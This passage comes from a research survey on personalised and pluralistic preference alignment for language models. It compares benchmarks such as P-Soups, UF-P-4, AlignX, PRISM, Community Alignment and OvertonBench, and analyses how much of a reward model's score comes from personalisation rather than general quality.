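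The wins and losses from the human evaluation in the paper's appendix do not match the human averages in its main results. Recalculating from the appendix totals gives multitask training about 57.5%, Prompted-MORL 57.2% and Personalized Soups 54.2%. Personalized Soups trails Prompted-MORL in both sets of figures, but it is unclear which method people liked best.

GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so its judgements might favour the methods that learned from its labels. That could help explain why personalised methods beat plain Tulu-7B, but not why GPT-4 put Personalized Soups ahead of Prompted-MORL, since both learned from GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 and the human judges both rated all three methods trained on the preferences above plain Tulu-7B and ordinary RLHF. They disagreed most about writing the preferences in the prompt, which GPT-4 rated well above ordinary RLHF and people rated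 slightly below it. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because Tulu-7B was a small model even in 2023 and newer models follow written instructions much more reliably.

Averages over the eight users also hide large differences. With GPT-4 as judge, Personalized Soups beat plain Tulu-7B by 100 to 52 for the four users who wanted elementary answers, but only by 73 to 64 for the four who wanted expert answers. For the two users who wanted both expert and informative answers, Personalized Soups lost 25 to 29. A model of this size may know too little to write for experts, however it is trained.

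Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4 ignore the users' preferences and judge which answers were better in general. Ordinary RLHF came first. The three methods trained on the preferences stayed roughly level with plain Tulu-7B, the model they started from. Personalised training therefore did not make the model less helpful, but it did not bring the improvement that ordinary RLHF did. Writing the preferences in the prompt did clearly worse.

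### Adding sassy and sarcastic answers

Jang and colleagues also tested how easily each method could take on preferences beyond the original six. They added sassy and sarcastic styles to the existing friendly and unfriendly ones, which raised the total to 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 4). They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16. For Personalized Soups, they trained one new policy for each new style and kept the existing six unchanged. With GPT-4 as judge, Personalized Soups won 59.06% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, compared with 53.04% on the original eight combinations.

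This shows that the method is easy to extend, but not that it transfers to an unseen dimension, because the sassy and sarcastic policies were each trained to produce their own style. Testing transfer would have required asking for sassy answers from a model built only from the original six policies. The new styles also belong to a dimension that the data already covered.

The experiments support a narrower transfer, to new combinations of familiar preferences. No policy in Personalized Soups was trained to be elementary, concise and friendly at once, yet the merged models performed about as well as Prompted-MORL, which was trained on every combination. The written preferences included in each prompt may partly explain this result. But Personalized Soups also beat Tulu-7B prompted with the same preferences, winning 55% of decided comparisons according to GPT-4 and 62.5% according to people,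 so the merged policies must also contribute.

### Reusing the pairs as a dataset

Later researchers have mostly used the preference pairs without the merging method. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat each of the six preferences as a separate user. After removing duplicates, they had the following numbers of comparisons.

| Preference | Comparisons |
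|---|---|
| Elementary | 8,959 |
| Expert | 9,069 |
| Concise | 8,239 |
| Informative | 8,626 |
| Friendly | 9,356 |
| Unfriendly | 9,222 |

The total is 53,471 comparisons, a little under one per prompt for each preference. Each of these users therefore has thousands of comparisons, far more than a typical PRISM participant. They are also simpler than the eight users in the original test. The "concise" user, for example, has no stated view on expertise or friendliness.

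Li, Zhou and colleagues also changed the task by withholding the written preferences, so their model had to learn what each user liked from that user's choices. Their method, P-DPO, adds a small set of learned numbers for each user to the model's input and trains them together with the model, using a version of the DPO loss. With GPT-4 as judge, the trained model's answers won 89% of comparisons with plain Tulu-7B on average, and 70% with a Tulu-7B that was given the user's preference.

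The benefit again depended on the preference. P-DPO beat plain Tulu-7B in every comparison for the concise user but in only 60% for the informative user. For the informative user, it won just 48% of comparisons with the Tulu-7B that was given the preference. A model that already tends to give full answers has little room to improve for that user.

*BAPO* (2024) also removes the written preferences from the P-Soups prompts, so that the same prompt can appear with different preferences. This changes the task considerably, because a model given only past choices has to infer the preference instead of following an instruction such as "concise and to the point". Results from both versions can be reported under the name P-Soups.

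### Do opposed preferences share the same answers?

A P-Soups score is also hard to interpret without knowing whether users with opposite preferences judged the same pairs of answers. Suppose the elementary user and the expert user both judged one simple and one technical explanation of inflation. They would choose different answers, but a user-blind scorer has to rank the answers the same way for both, so it would be right for one user and wrong for the other, giving it an accuracy of exactly 50%.

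If each user has separate pairs of answers, a scorer can infer the user's preference from the answers alone. Two simple explanations suggest a user who wants simple answers, and two technical ones suggest a user who wants expert-level answers. A scorer given no information about the user could therefore do well on both users' pairs by learning to pick the simpler of two simple answers and the more technical of two technical ones.

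Jang and colleagues' account suggests that each preference has its own answer pairs, since Tulu-30B wrote both answers under the same preference that GPT-4 then used to choose between them. Later descriptions conflict with this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, count about 53,000 samples from six users and report that users disagreed about 100% of the pairs, which is possible only if more than one user judged each pair. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes answers in contrasting styles, which suggests that a simple answer is compared with a technical one. The text of *FaST*, by Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), groups P-Soups with datasets that tailor the prompts or answers to each user, but the paper's comparison table lists the prompts and answers as common to all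 users.

The negative answers might explain the conflict. If the negative answer for the elementary user is the one Tulu-30B wrote for the expert user, then both users have comparisons between the same two answers, with opposite labels. Comparisons between two positive answers would still be separate. This is a guess, but it could be checked by matching the answer texts across the six sets of comparisons. The summaries are not reliable enough to decide the matter, and they differ on simpler points too. Li, Zhou and colleagues say Tulu-7B wrote the answers, while Jang and colleagues say Tulu-30B wrote them and use Tulu-7B only as the model to be trained.

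Even if the pairs are shared, such thorough disagreement is artificial. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the deliberate use of opposed preferences and warn that results may not generalise to real applications. They found some disagreement on only 49% of pairs in a dataset of Reddit post summaries judged by five people. They also treat the simulated users as perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Of the three datasets they tested, P-Soups showed the largest gain from personalisation, as its design would suggest.

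Thonet and colleagues built a small dataset, ELIP, that avoids the uncertainty about shared answers. It keeps the three P-Soups dimensions but replaces the unfriendly style with an impersonal one. GPT-4o wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, then chose a favourite for each of eight users, who together cover every combination of preferences. The four answers to a question are the same for all eight users, and each choice has to balance three preferences.

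## Which preferences do the benchmarks cover?

A personalised model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another because the two cover different kinds of preference. Most preferences fall into four kinds, and a single request, such as asking a chatbot what to cook for six friends on Friday, can involve all four.

- Universal quality: the recipe should work and should feed six people.
- Style and form: one person wants a bare list of steps, and another wants a chatty answer that explains each step.
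- Moral or political values: one person avoids meat because of how farms treat animals, and another finds unprompted vegetarian suggestions preachy.
- Facts about the person: one of the guests has a nut allergy, or the cook has no oven.

Facts about a user, such as a nut allergy, differ from tastes because nearly everyone who knew about the allergy would pick the same recipe. Facts are also harder to infer, since someone's choices between answers about tax may reveal a taste for brevity that carries over to cooking, but will not reveal a nut allergy. The distinction is not always clear, however. P-Soups treats expertise as a matter of how an answer is written, but a ten-year-old who asks for a simple explanation needs one for practical reasons.

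The table below compares six benchmarks, three of which this report has not yet discussed. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced UF-P-4, which simulates four users. Li and colleagues built the AlignX dataset around their 90 preference dimensions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of choices made by people in five countries.

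| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Kinds of preference | Dimension behind each pair known? | Both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-4 | GPT-4's scores | universal quality | yes | no, always more |
| P-Soups | GPT-4 and the instructions behind each answer | style and form | yes | yes |
| AlignX test set | random choice, with directions from Qwen2.5-14B | personality, interests and personal facts, with some quality and style | yes, as estimated by a model | yes |
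| PERSONA | GPT-4, writing for fictional people | mixed | no | not recorded |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | mixed, with many prompts about values | no | not recorded |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | mixed, with answers written to differ in values | no | not recorded |

None of the six benchmarks combines real people's choices with a known preference dimension for each pair. PRISM's participants rated how much qualities such as fluency had mattered to them, but only once per conversation. In Community Alignment, people explained 44% of their choices in writing, but a researcher would have to work out the dimension from those explanations.

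### UF-P-4: four universal values

Poddar and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty (admitting uncertainty) and truthfulness (getting facts right). They took 64,000 pairs of answers and created four simulated users, each of whom considers only one score. The honesty user, for instance, prefers the answer with the higher honesty score, regardless of how helpful it is.

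They then removed every pair on which all four users agreed, as well as ties from each user's set. The table shows this for three invented pairs, each with answers A and B.

| Higher helpfulness | Higher honesty | Higher instruction-following | Higher truthfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | dropped for everyone |
| A | B | A | B | kept for all four users |
| A | B | A | tie | kept for all but the truthfulness user |

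About 7,500 pairs per user remained, or 12% of the original collection. A simpler version, UF-P-2, has only a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and keeps only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which they disagree. These universal values therefore seldom conflict in the collection. GPT-4's helpfulness and honesty scores ranked the answers in opposite orders for only about 6% of pairs, and for the rest the scores agreed or at least one of them was tied.

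The filtering also limits how well a reward model can do without user information. In UF-P-2, every pair appears with opposite labels for the two users, and such a model scored 49.8%. It scored 53.5% on UF-P-4. As *CoPL* (2025) notes, UF-P-4 allows some of the users to agree, so a model that follows the majority preference can do slightly better than chance. Poddar and colleagues' own method, which infers a user's preferences from two to eight earlier choices, reached 61.5%. They point out that some of those choices carry little information because two users may have made the same one.

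All four users have a positive preference direction, so none of them prefers a less truthful answer. UF-P-4 therefore tests whether a model can identify which universal value a person puts first when two such values conflict. People do differ in this way, but the difference is narrow, and the simulated users exaggerate it. A real person who cares a lot about honesty would still give some weight to helpfulness.

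### AlignX: 90 dimensions and a model's guesses

Li and colleagues drew the 90 dimensions of AlignX from three sources.

| Source | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | agreeableness, need for autonomy, saving habits |
| Alignment research | 7 | harmlessness, honesty, complexity |
| Tags on social platforms | 43 | cars, parenting, weddings, stationery |

The psychological group includes the Big Five personality traits, 16 dimensions based on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and 17 from Henry Murray's list of psychological needs. Age group and gender make up the rest.

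The list is broad, but almost half its dimensions are interests, and knowing that someone likes cars barely helps predict which of two replies about a tax return they would prefer. Only a few dimensions, such as concise or detailed communication, describe how an answer is written. None is a position on a moral or political question. The closest are general dispositions such as the need for deference, which covers obedience to authority and rules.

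The dataset contains 1,311,622 preference pairs, and 93% of them come from Reddit, where many people comment on the same post. Li and colleagues turned these comments into preference pairs in four steps.

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, rated every comment on every dimension at one of three levels. For neuroticism, it judged whether the comment suggested a highly neurotic writer, a less neurotic one, or neither.
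2. A clustering algorithm sorted the comments on each post into three groups with similar ratings.
3. The program picked two groups at random, took one comment from each, and labelled one of the two as preferred.
4. On each dimension, the direction was positive if the preferred comment had the higher rating, negative if it had the lower one, and neutral if the ratings were equal.

The program also built the person to fit the choice, and no Reddit user chose between the comments. It searched other posts for 16 comments with ratings similar to those of the preferred comment, and for 16 pairs similar to the target pair. Qwen2.5-14B then took the two target comments as input and generated a description of someone who would prefer the first. The finished persona had to match the pair's direction on at least one dimension. The blunt person who preferred the harsh reply about a ten-year-old's learning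 disabilities is one such composite.

The random labels prevent a model from succeeding by picking the better-written comment, because neither comment is more likely to be the preferred one. A score well above 50% must therefore come from using the persona. Three off-the-shelf language models scored between 47% and 52% on the AlignX test set, even though they received the personas.

Using the persona well may not mean predicting what a real person likes. The method assumes that people prefer answers resembling what they would write themselves, so a neurotic persona is taken to prefer the reply that sounds neurotic, though a real anxious person might well prefer a calm one. Qwen2.5-14B also wrote the persona descriptions after seeing both answers, so it could include whatever distinguished the two. Models trained on AlignX were right about 91% of the time with a description and about 60% with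 past comments or choices.

Li and colleagues built the test set in the same way. It has 3,716 cases covering all 90 dimensions, balanced between positive and negative directions. With about 41 cases per dimension, accuracy on any one dimension has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The set can therefore be used to test whether a model handles the whole range of dimensions, but it has too few cases per dimension to identify which ones the model handles well.

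The remaining 7% of AlignX comes from existing alignment datasets, which Li and colleagues added to preserve universal values. Nearly 72,000 of these pairs come from UltraFeedback, the source of UF-P-4. None of the test cases appear in the training data, but a model trained on AlignX has still been trained on data similar to UF-P-4.

### Written preferences and remembered facts

Several other benchmarks cover preferences that users state explicitly. The Multifaceted Collection (2024) pairs each request with written descriptions of what a user wants, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. A model trained on it learns to follow stated preferences, which is easier than inferring them from a user's past choices.

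PrefEval (2025) tests whether a model remembers a preference that a user revealed early in a long conversation. The user later asks a question to which that preference is relevant. For example, someone might mention a fear of flying and later ask for holiday ideas. PersonaMem (2025) spreads such information over many sessions with a simulated user whose circumstances and tastes change. These two benchmarks come closest to covering the fourth kind of preference, facts about the person. In both, a model that is good at judging taste can still fail because it forgot or overlooked something.

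PersonalLLM (2024) simulates each user as a weighted mix of existing reward models instead of describing the user. Users differ in the weight given to each model's scores, which makes it easy to create many distinct users. However, the differences between them are unlabelled, and most of the underlying reward models were trained on judgements of general quality.

### Does PRISM mostly measure universal values?

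Li and colleagues list PRISM's preference dimensions as unknown. In a footnote, however, they say they inspected the data by hand and found that most pairs reflected combinations of universal values, such as greater friendliness or empathy. They therefore left PRISM out of an experiment that reversed users' preferences.

This is surprising because Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to capture disagreement. They believed it was the first human feedback dataset to target prompts about values and controversies across cultures. If the footnote is right, a high PRISM score might mainly show that a model recognises good answers.

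The footnote is weak evidence. Li and colleagues do not report how many pairs they read, how they selected them, how many people read them, or what would have counted as a personal value. Someone who already knows which reply won can also usually find a general virtue in it. If a participant preferred a warm reply about grief, a reader might credit its empathy, but another participant might have found the same reply cloying. Only one person judged each pair in PRISM, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether a preference was general or personal. They also cannot calculate the share of pairs on which users disagree, which is how Dong and colleagues measure the need for personalisation.

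Friendliness is also a doubtful example of a universal value. In Li and colleagues' own example of the parent seeking advice, the persona prefers the unfriendly reply, and P-Soups includes users who want unfriendly answers. Preferences unrelated to morality or politics can still vary from person to person.

Some of Kirk and colleagues' results are nevertheless consistent with the footnote. In the survey, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important. When they wrote instructions for an imaginary AI, the main themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, which few people would object to. But these are statements about AI in general, and people who agree on them may still choose differently between two replies.

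Other researchers take the opposite view of PRISM. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes PRISM and Chatbot Arena as varied enough between individuals for research on pluralistic alignment. *PEARL* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 11.5 points between the average ratings of 1,395 PRISM participants and calls this substantial disagreement. But the averages could also differ because some participants rate more generously than others, even if they would rank every set of replies identically, or because they rated replies to different questions.

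Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment on PRISM's replies. They used two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified as the main ways values vary around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

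The researchers kept PRISM's opening prompts and replies but discarded the participants' ratings. GPT-4o relabelled the pairs of replies, always choosing the one closer to one end of a dimension, such as the more traditional one, to simulate a user with perfectly consistent values. The researchers then trained models on these choices with several standard methods, including DPO. The models' answers hardly moved in the chosen direction, beating the original models' answers only about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers replaced PRISM's replies with ones written to express diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%.

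The replies in PRISM therefore seem to differ too little on these two dimensions for a model to learn from them. Even a controversial question may get only neutral replies. For example, someone who asks whether abortion is wrong and receives four balanced summaries has to choose by clarity, tone or length, however strong their views are.

The experiment does not cover every value, and it used GPT-4o's labels instead of people's. GPT-4o matched hand labels on 86% of test pairs for the traditional–secular dimension and 78% for the other dimension, so labelling errors may explain some of the failure. The experiment also tested whether the pairs could change how a model writes, which may take a stronger signal than predicting someone's next choice. Even so, it supports half of Li and colleagues' remark. PRISM probably contains less information about moral and political values than its prompts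 suggest. How much of the rest is universal quality and how much is personal taste in style remains unknown.

### Community Alignment: giving people different answers to choose from

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and the last was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

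In the study's example of such a difference, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer might mention the support that faith can bring, and another might say that healing takes time. On average, people's choices fell near the middle of both dimensions, but every country had many people towards each end. The 21 language models in the study nearly always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression when they replied in English. The range of their answers included only 41% of people's preferences.

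Drawing several answers from the same model added little variety in values. Only 15% of sets of four contained an answer that favoured traditional values, and 30% contained one that favoured survival values. Asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised those shares to 60% and 53%, so the models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

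The Community Alignment dataset uses this method to collect preferences. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Llama. The table compares the result with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
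| Prompts judged by at least ten people | none | 2,582 |

A comparison here is one set of answers, which can yield several preference pairs. The prompts judged by ten or more people fill the largest gap in PRISM because they show directly where people disagree about the same answers. The conversations also appear to be more personal than those in older datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found relatively more moral and interpersonal content in them, and more about how users see themselves, than in Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

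Because people chose among answers designed to differ, the dataset may overstate how often users of an ordinary chatbot would disagree about the answers they see. It is better suited to learning what people prefer than to estimating how much personalisation would improve everyday use.

### Testing whether answers represent a range of views

A model that predicts individual preferences well may still represent a population badly, so Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat personalisation as related to but distinct from pluralistic alignment. They reviewed 70 works and found 29 that both stated a pluralistic aim and compared models with real human data. Most of these tested whether models could adopt a given group's perspective or match the distribution of opinions in a population. Only four tested Overton pluralism, which means presenting all reasonable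 views in one answer, and none did so separately for particular countries or social groups.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these tests, OvertonBench, which was built with 1,208 Americans. Its 60 questions include 45 from PRISM's values-guided conversations. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to group people who thought alike. A reply covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5, and the reply's score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

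For a question on gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws and one mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. Those two groups made up about 66% of participants, so the same reply would score 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, and pooling the best replies from all eight models would have scored 0.69. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. About 60 people answered each question, and the 0.17 baseline implies roughly six groups per question, or about ten people in each. With groups this small, a few unusual ratings could change whether a viewpoint counted as covered.

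Covering more views does not always make an answer better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonBench score always rises as a reply adds perspectives, although longer replies are harder to read and one group may approve less of a reply that includes another group's view. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring validity as well as coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{human-held views in the reply}}{\text{all human-held views}}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{human-held views in the reply}}{\text{all views in the reply}}$$

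If people hold five views on a question and a reply presents ten, including four of those five, its coverage is 0.8 but its validity is 0.4.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measure coverage with PluralEval, which breaks people's written responses to a question into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's reply includes. The method doesn't require people to rate replies. They found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. This conflicts directly with personalisation, since a model that adapts to its user's opinions may stop mentioning others. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests a more basic skill, asking models to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph or match a passage to the opinion it expresses. A model could do well on these tasks and still leave most opinions out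 of its own answers.

### What the benchmarks barely cover

The largest gap in the benchmarks is moral disagreement along known dimensions. The dimensions in P-Soups are known, but none of them is moral. PRISM and Community Alignment cover moral subjects but don't label the dimension on which each pair of answers differs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey comes closest. In 70% of its prompts, the answers represented known positions on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and about 5,000 people judged each prompt. But each person saw only about 14 such prompts, which leaves few choices for learning someone's values and testing the result. Two broad dimensions also miss many differences, such as those between equally religious people who disagree about immigration or the death penalty.

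The benchmarks also cover few languages. P-Soups is in English, and PRISM is almost entirely in English. Community Alignment adds French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but not Chinese, Arabic or any African language. Results in English may not carry over to other languages, because the same method of collecting answers could reveal different preferences in each. In the survey prompts, models leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

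Few benchmarks deal with preferences that change. Guan and colleagues consider the lack of a standard test for such shifts a weakness of the field. *PEARL*, which studies how a model can forget outdated preferences, needs data with lasting user identities, information about each user, numerical ratings and several answers to each prompt. Of the public datasets it compares, only PRISM has all four, but PRISM's ratings all date from a single month. Most of the participants who returned for PRISM-X still agreed with their written instructions, but these are broad enough that they may still hold after many everyday tastes have changed. PersonaMem includes changing preferences, but its users are simulated, so it shows whether a model can keep up with scripted changes and not how real preferences develop. Wu and Bodhwani point out that separating lasting preferences from temporary ones requires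 repeated observations of the same people. Without them, it is hard to tell from the data whether someone's taste has changed or they chose carelessly.

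## Does a high score show personalisation or general quality?

A model can pick the answer a person prefers because it has learned that person's taste, or because nearly everyone would pick the same answer. Pairwise accuracy counts both as correct. To tell how much of a score comes from personalisation, researchers need to know how well a model could do without any information about the person.

### The best score a user-blind scorer can reach

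Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A in some pair, and the rest prefer B. A user-blind scorer ranks the two answers the same way for everyone, so it is right for a share $p$ of people if it puts A first and for a share $1-p$ if it puts B first. The best it can do is the larger of the two. Averaging over all $N$ pairs in a benchmark gives the highest score available without personalisation:

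$$\text{user-blind ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\ 1-p_i)$$

If 90% of people prefer A, a scorer that ignores differences between users can reach at most 90% accuracy on that pair. If people split evenly, the ceiling is 50%. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of pair has a ceiling of 70%. A model that scores 65% may be using no information about its users, but one that scores 80% must be using some. If the prompts contain clues about who is asking, as PRISM's do, a scorer can pass the ceiling without being given a persona.

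People also choose inconsistently, which lowers the best possible score for every model. Suppose 90 of 100 people prefer A, and 10% of choices go against what the person really prefers. Then 81 people choose A because they prefer it, and one who prefers B chooses A by mistake, so the best user-blind score is 82%. A perfect model of each person's taste would score only 90%.

| Share who prefer A | Mistaken choices | Best user-blind score | Best personalised score | Difference |
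|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 50% | none | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

In general, if $m$ is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and a share $e$ of choices are mistakes, personalisation can add at most $(1-m)(1-2e)$. The gain can be large only if people disagree with one another and each person chooses consistently.

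There is little data on how consistent raters are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared the same answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If mistakes are independent and equally likely each time, about 15% of strong choices and 29% of slight ones are mistakes. A perfect model of these people would then score about 85% and 71%. PRISM contains a few accidental repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a participant who scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. That difference is more than three times the ten-point gap that researchers commonly treat as a real preference when they convert PRISM's ratings into pairs.

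PRISM cannot be used to estimate $p$, because only one person judged each pair. The observed share is therefore always 100% or 0%, so the formula would give a ceiling of 100% however much people disagree.

### Gains are larger where users disagree

Dong and colleagues calculated how often users disagree in three datasets where several users judged the same pairs. P-Soups has six simulated users, the Reddit summaries have five human judges, and PersonalLLM has eight existing reward models acting as users. They also measured how often each user agreed with the majority. A scorer that always followed the majority would score the average of these agreement rates, so that average is an estimate of the user-blind ceiling, the best score possible without knowing who the user is.

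They then trained reward models on each dataset in several ways. The table shows the accuracy of three approaches with the most training data: one model trained on everyone's pooled choices, a separate model for each user, and the reward-model version of Li, Zhou and colleagues' method, which trains one model with a set of learned numbers for each user.

| | P-Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
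|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Users' agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared model with user information | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The shared model beat the pooled one by 37 points on P-Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on the Reddit summaries. Its 86% on P-Soups is far above what any scorer that ignores who the user is could reach. On PersonalLLM, such a scorer could reach about 86% at most, because one user agreed with the majority 33% of the time and none did so more than 93% of the time. A score of 88% is just above that limit. On the Reddit summaries, the best personalised model scored well below the 81% or more that following the majority would achieve. Its small advantage over the pooled model might reflect better learning of general quality. The majority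 figure is somewhat inflated, however, because each person's own choice counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would appear to agree with the majority 69% of the time.

Dong and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts how much personalisation helps. Their results are consistent with this, but they cover only three datasets, and the two with large gains have simulated users who never make mistakes. Disagreement is also hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of users, since a group of eight is more likely than a group of five to include at least one dissenter. When only pairs where at least 30% of users dissent are counted, the Reddit summaries have more disagreement than PersonalLLM (27% against 16%) but a smaller gain. Inconsistent human choices may explain part of the difference.

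The pooled model scored 49% on P-Soups, which also suggests that users with opposing preferences share answer pairs, at least in the version Dong and colleagues used. With separate pairs, the model would probably have scored above 50%.

An average score can hide which users benefit. PersonalLLM's most unusual user agreed with the majority 33% of the time. For this user, a pooled model was 35% accurate, a shared model 57% and a separate one 71%, even though the shared model was the most accurate for most of the other users.

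Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation damages a reward model's other abilities. Their starting model scored 92% on the safety questions and 84% on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a general test for reward models. After training on individual P-Soups users, it scored 82% and 77%. They call this loss a "personalization tax" and warn that personalising a model can make it less safe. But the pooled model, which was not personalised, fell much further, to 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning. On the other two datasets, pooled training also reduced safety scores more than individual training did. The losses are therefore more likely to come from the training data, or from fine-tuning in general, than from personalisation.

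### User-blind models do well on PRISM

Nobody can calculate PRISM's ceiling, so the best available substitute is to train and test a user-blind model on PRISM. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* includes this comparison on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench. The table gives results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
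| Language model as judge, no user information | 52.8% |
| The same judge with a persona and past choices | 55.2% |
| Best of three earlier personalised reward models | 58.2% |
| User-blind reward model, fine-tuned | 64.3% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with a persona | 63.1% |

The user-blind model beats every model in the first three rows, which on their own would suggest that personalisation works. Adding a persona to the user-blind model makes no clear difference, given a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The comparison is not quite fair to the earlier personalised models, because the user-blind model also trained on the unfiltered data. Still, fitting a model to PRISM in general helped more than any of these ways of fitting it to a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a similar result on Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, where a judge with SynthesizeMe's personas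 chose texts no better than a judge without them.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained seven personalised reward models and a user-blind one on PRISM, all from the same small Qwen model. On people not in the training data, the user-blind model scored 64.5% and the personalised ones scored between 49.1% and 62.7%. Rezk and colleagues criticise earlier papers for leaving out user-blind baselines and releasing code that does not reproduce their results. They also had to modify at least one method, PReF, so its score may not reflect the original. The best personalised model did beat the user-blind one, 87% to 74%, on a set of Reddit summaries with simple differences in style.

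A personalised model can beat a standard reward model even when its personalisation adds almost nothing to accuracy. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) designed a reward model with one part shared by all users and another specific to each. On Community Alignment, the full model was 3 points more accurate than the off-the-shelf reward model it was built on. When they switched off the user-specific part, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from the shared part. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the model predicted a person's choices about as well with someone else's user-specific part as with their own.

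A result like this could mean that the data contain no individual preferences or that the method cannot find them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, so that one group of users liked something another group disliked. With 15 pairs per user, about what PRISM offers, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find a strong, simple preference in this amount of data. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants may still have weaker preferences, or ones that this kind of model cannot represent.

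### Personalized RewardBench

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test in which general quality would not help. The test is unrelated to PersonalRewardBench, despite the similar name. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different person, taken from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people posted online. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each comes with about five criteria that describe what the person wanted from an answer.

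Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, each up to 100 words long and based on the person's earlier posts. For one answer, Ma and colleagues gave the model the criteria as things the person expected to see. For the other, they presented the same criteria as things the person did not want and told the model to avoid them. The benchmark always counts the answer that meets the criteria as the preferred one.

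Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Gemini-3-Flash rewrote the ones they found unsatisfactory. The table gives the average ratings across the three subject areas.

| | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.97 | 4.65 | 0.31 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 | 0.43 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 | 0.53 |
| Fit with personal criteria | 4.89 | 1.46 | 3.42 |

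The rejected answers were worse on every measure of general quality, although Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ "exclusively" in how well they suit the person. Personal fit is certainly the largest difference, but an average gap of half a point in general quality can matter a great deal for pairwise accuracy. If the rejected answer were one point less helpful in half the pairs and equally helpful in the rest, a user-blind scorer that detected every difference and chose at random when there was none would score 75%. Annotators may have marked the rejected answers down on helpfulness because they could see that these answers missed the criteria, in which case the real gap in quality would be smaller.

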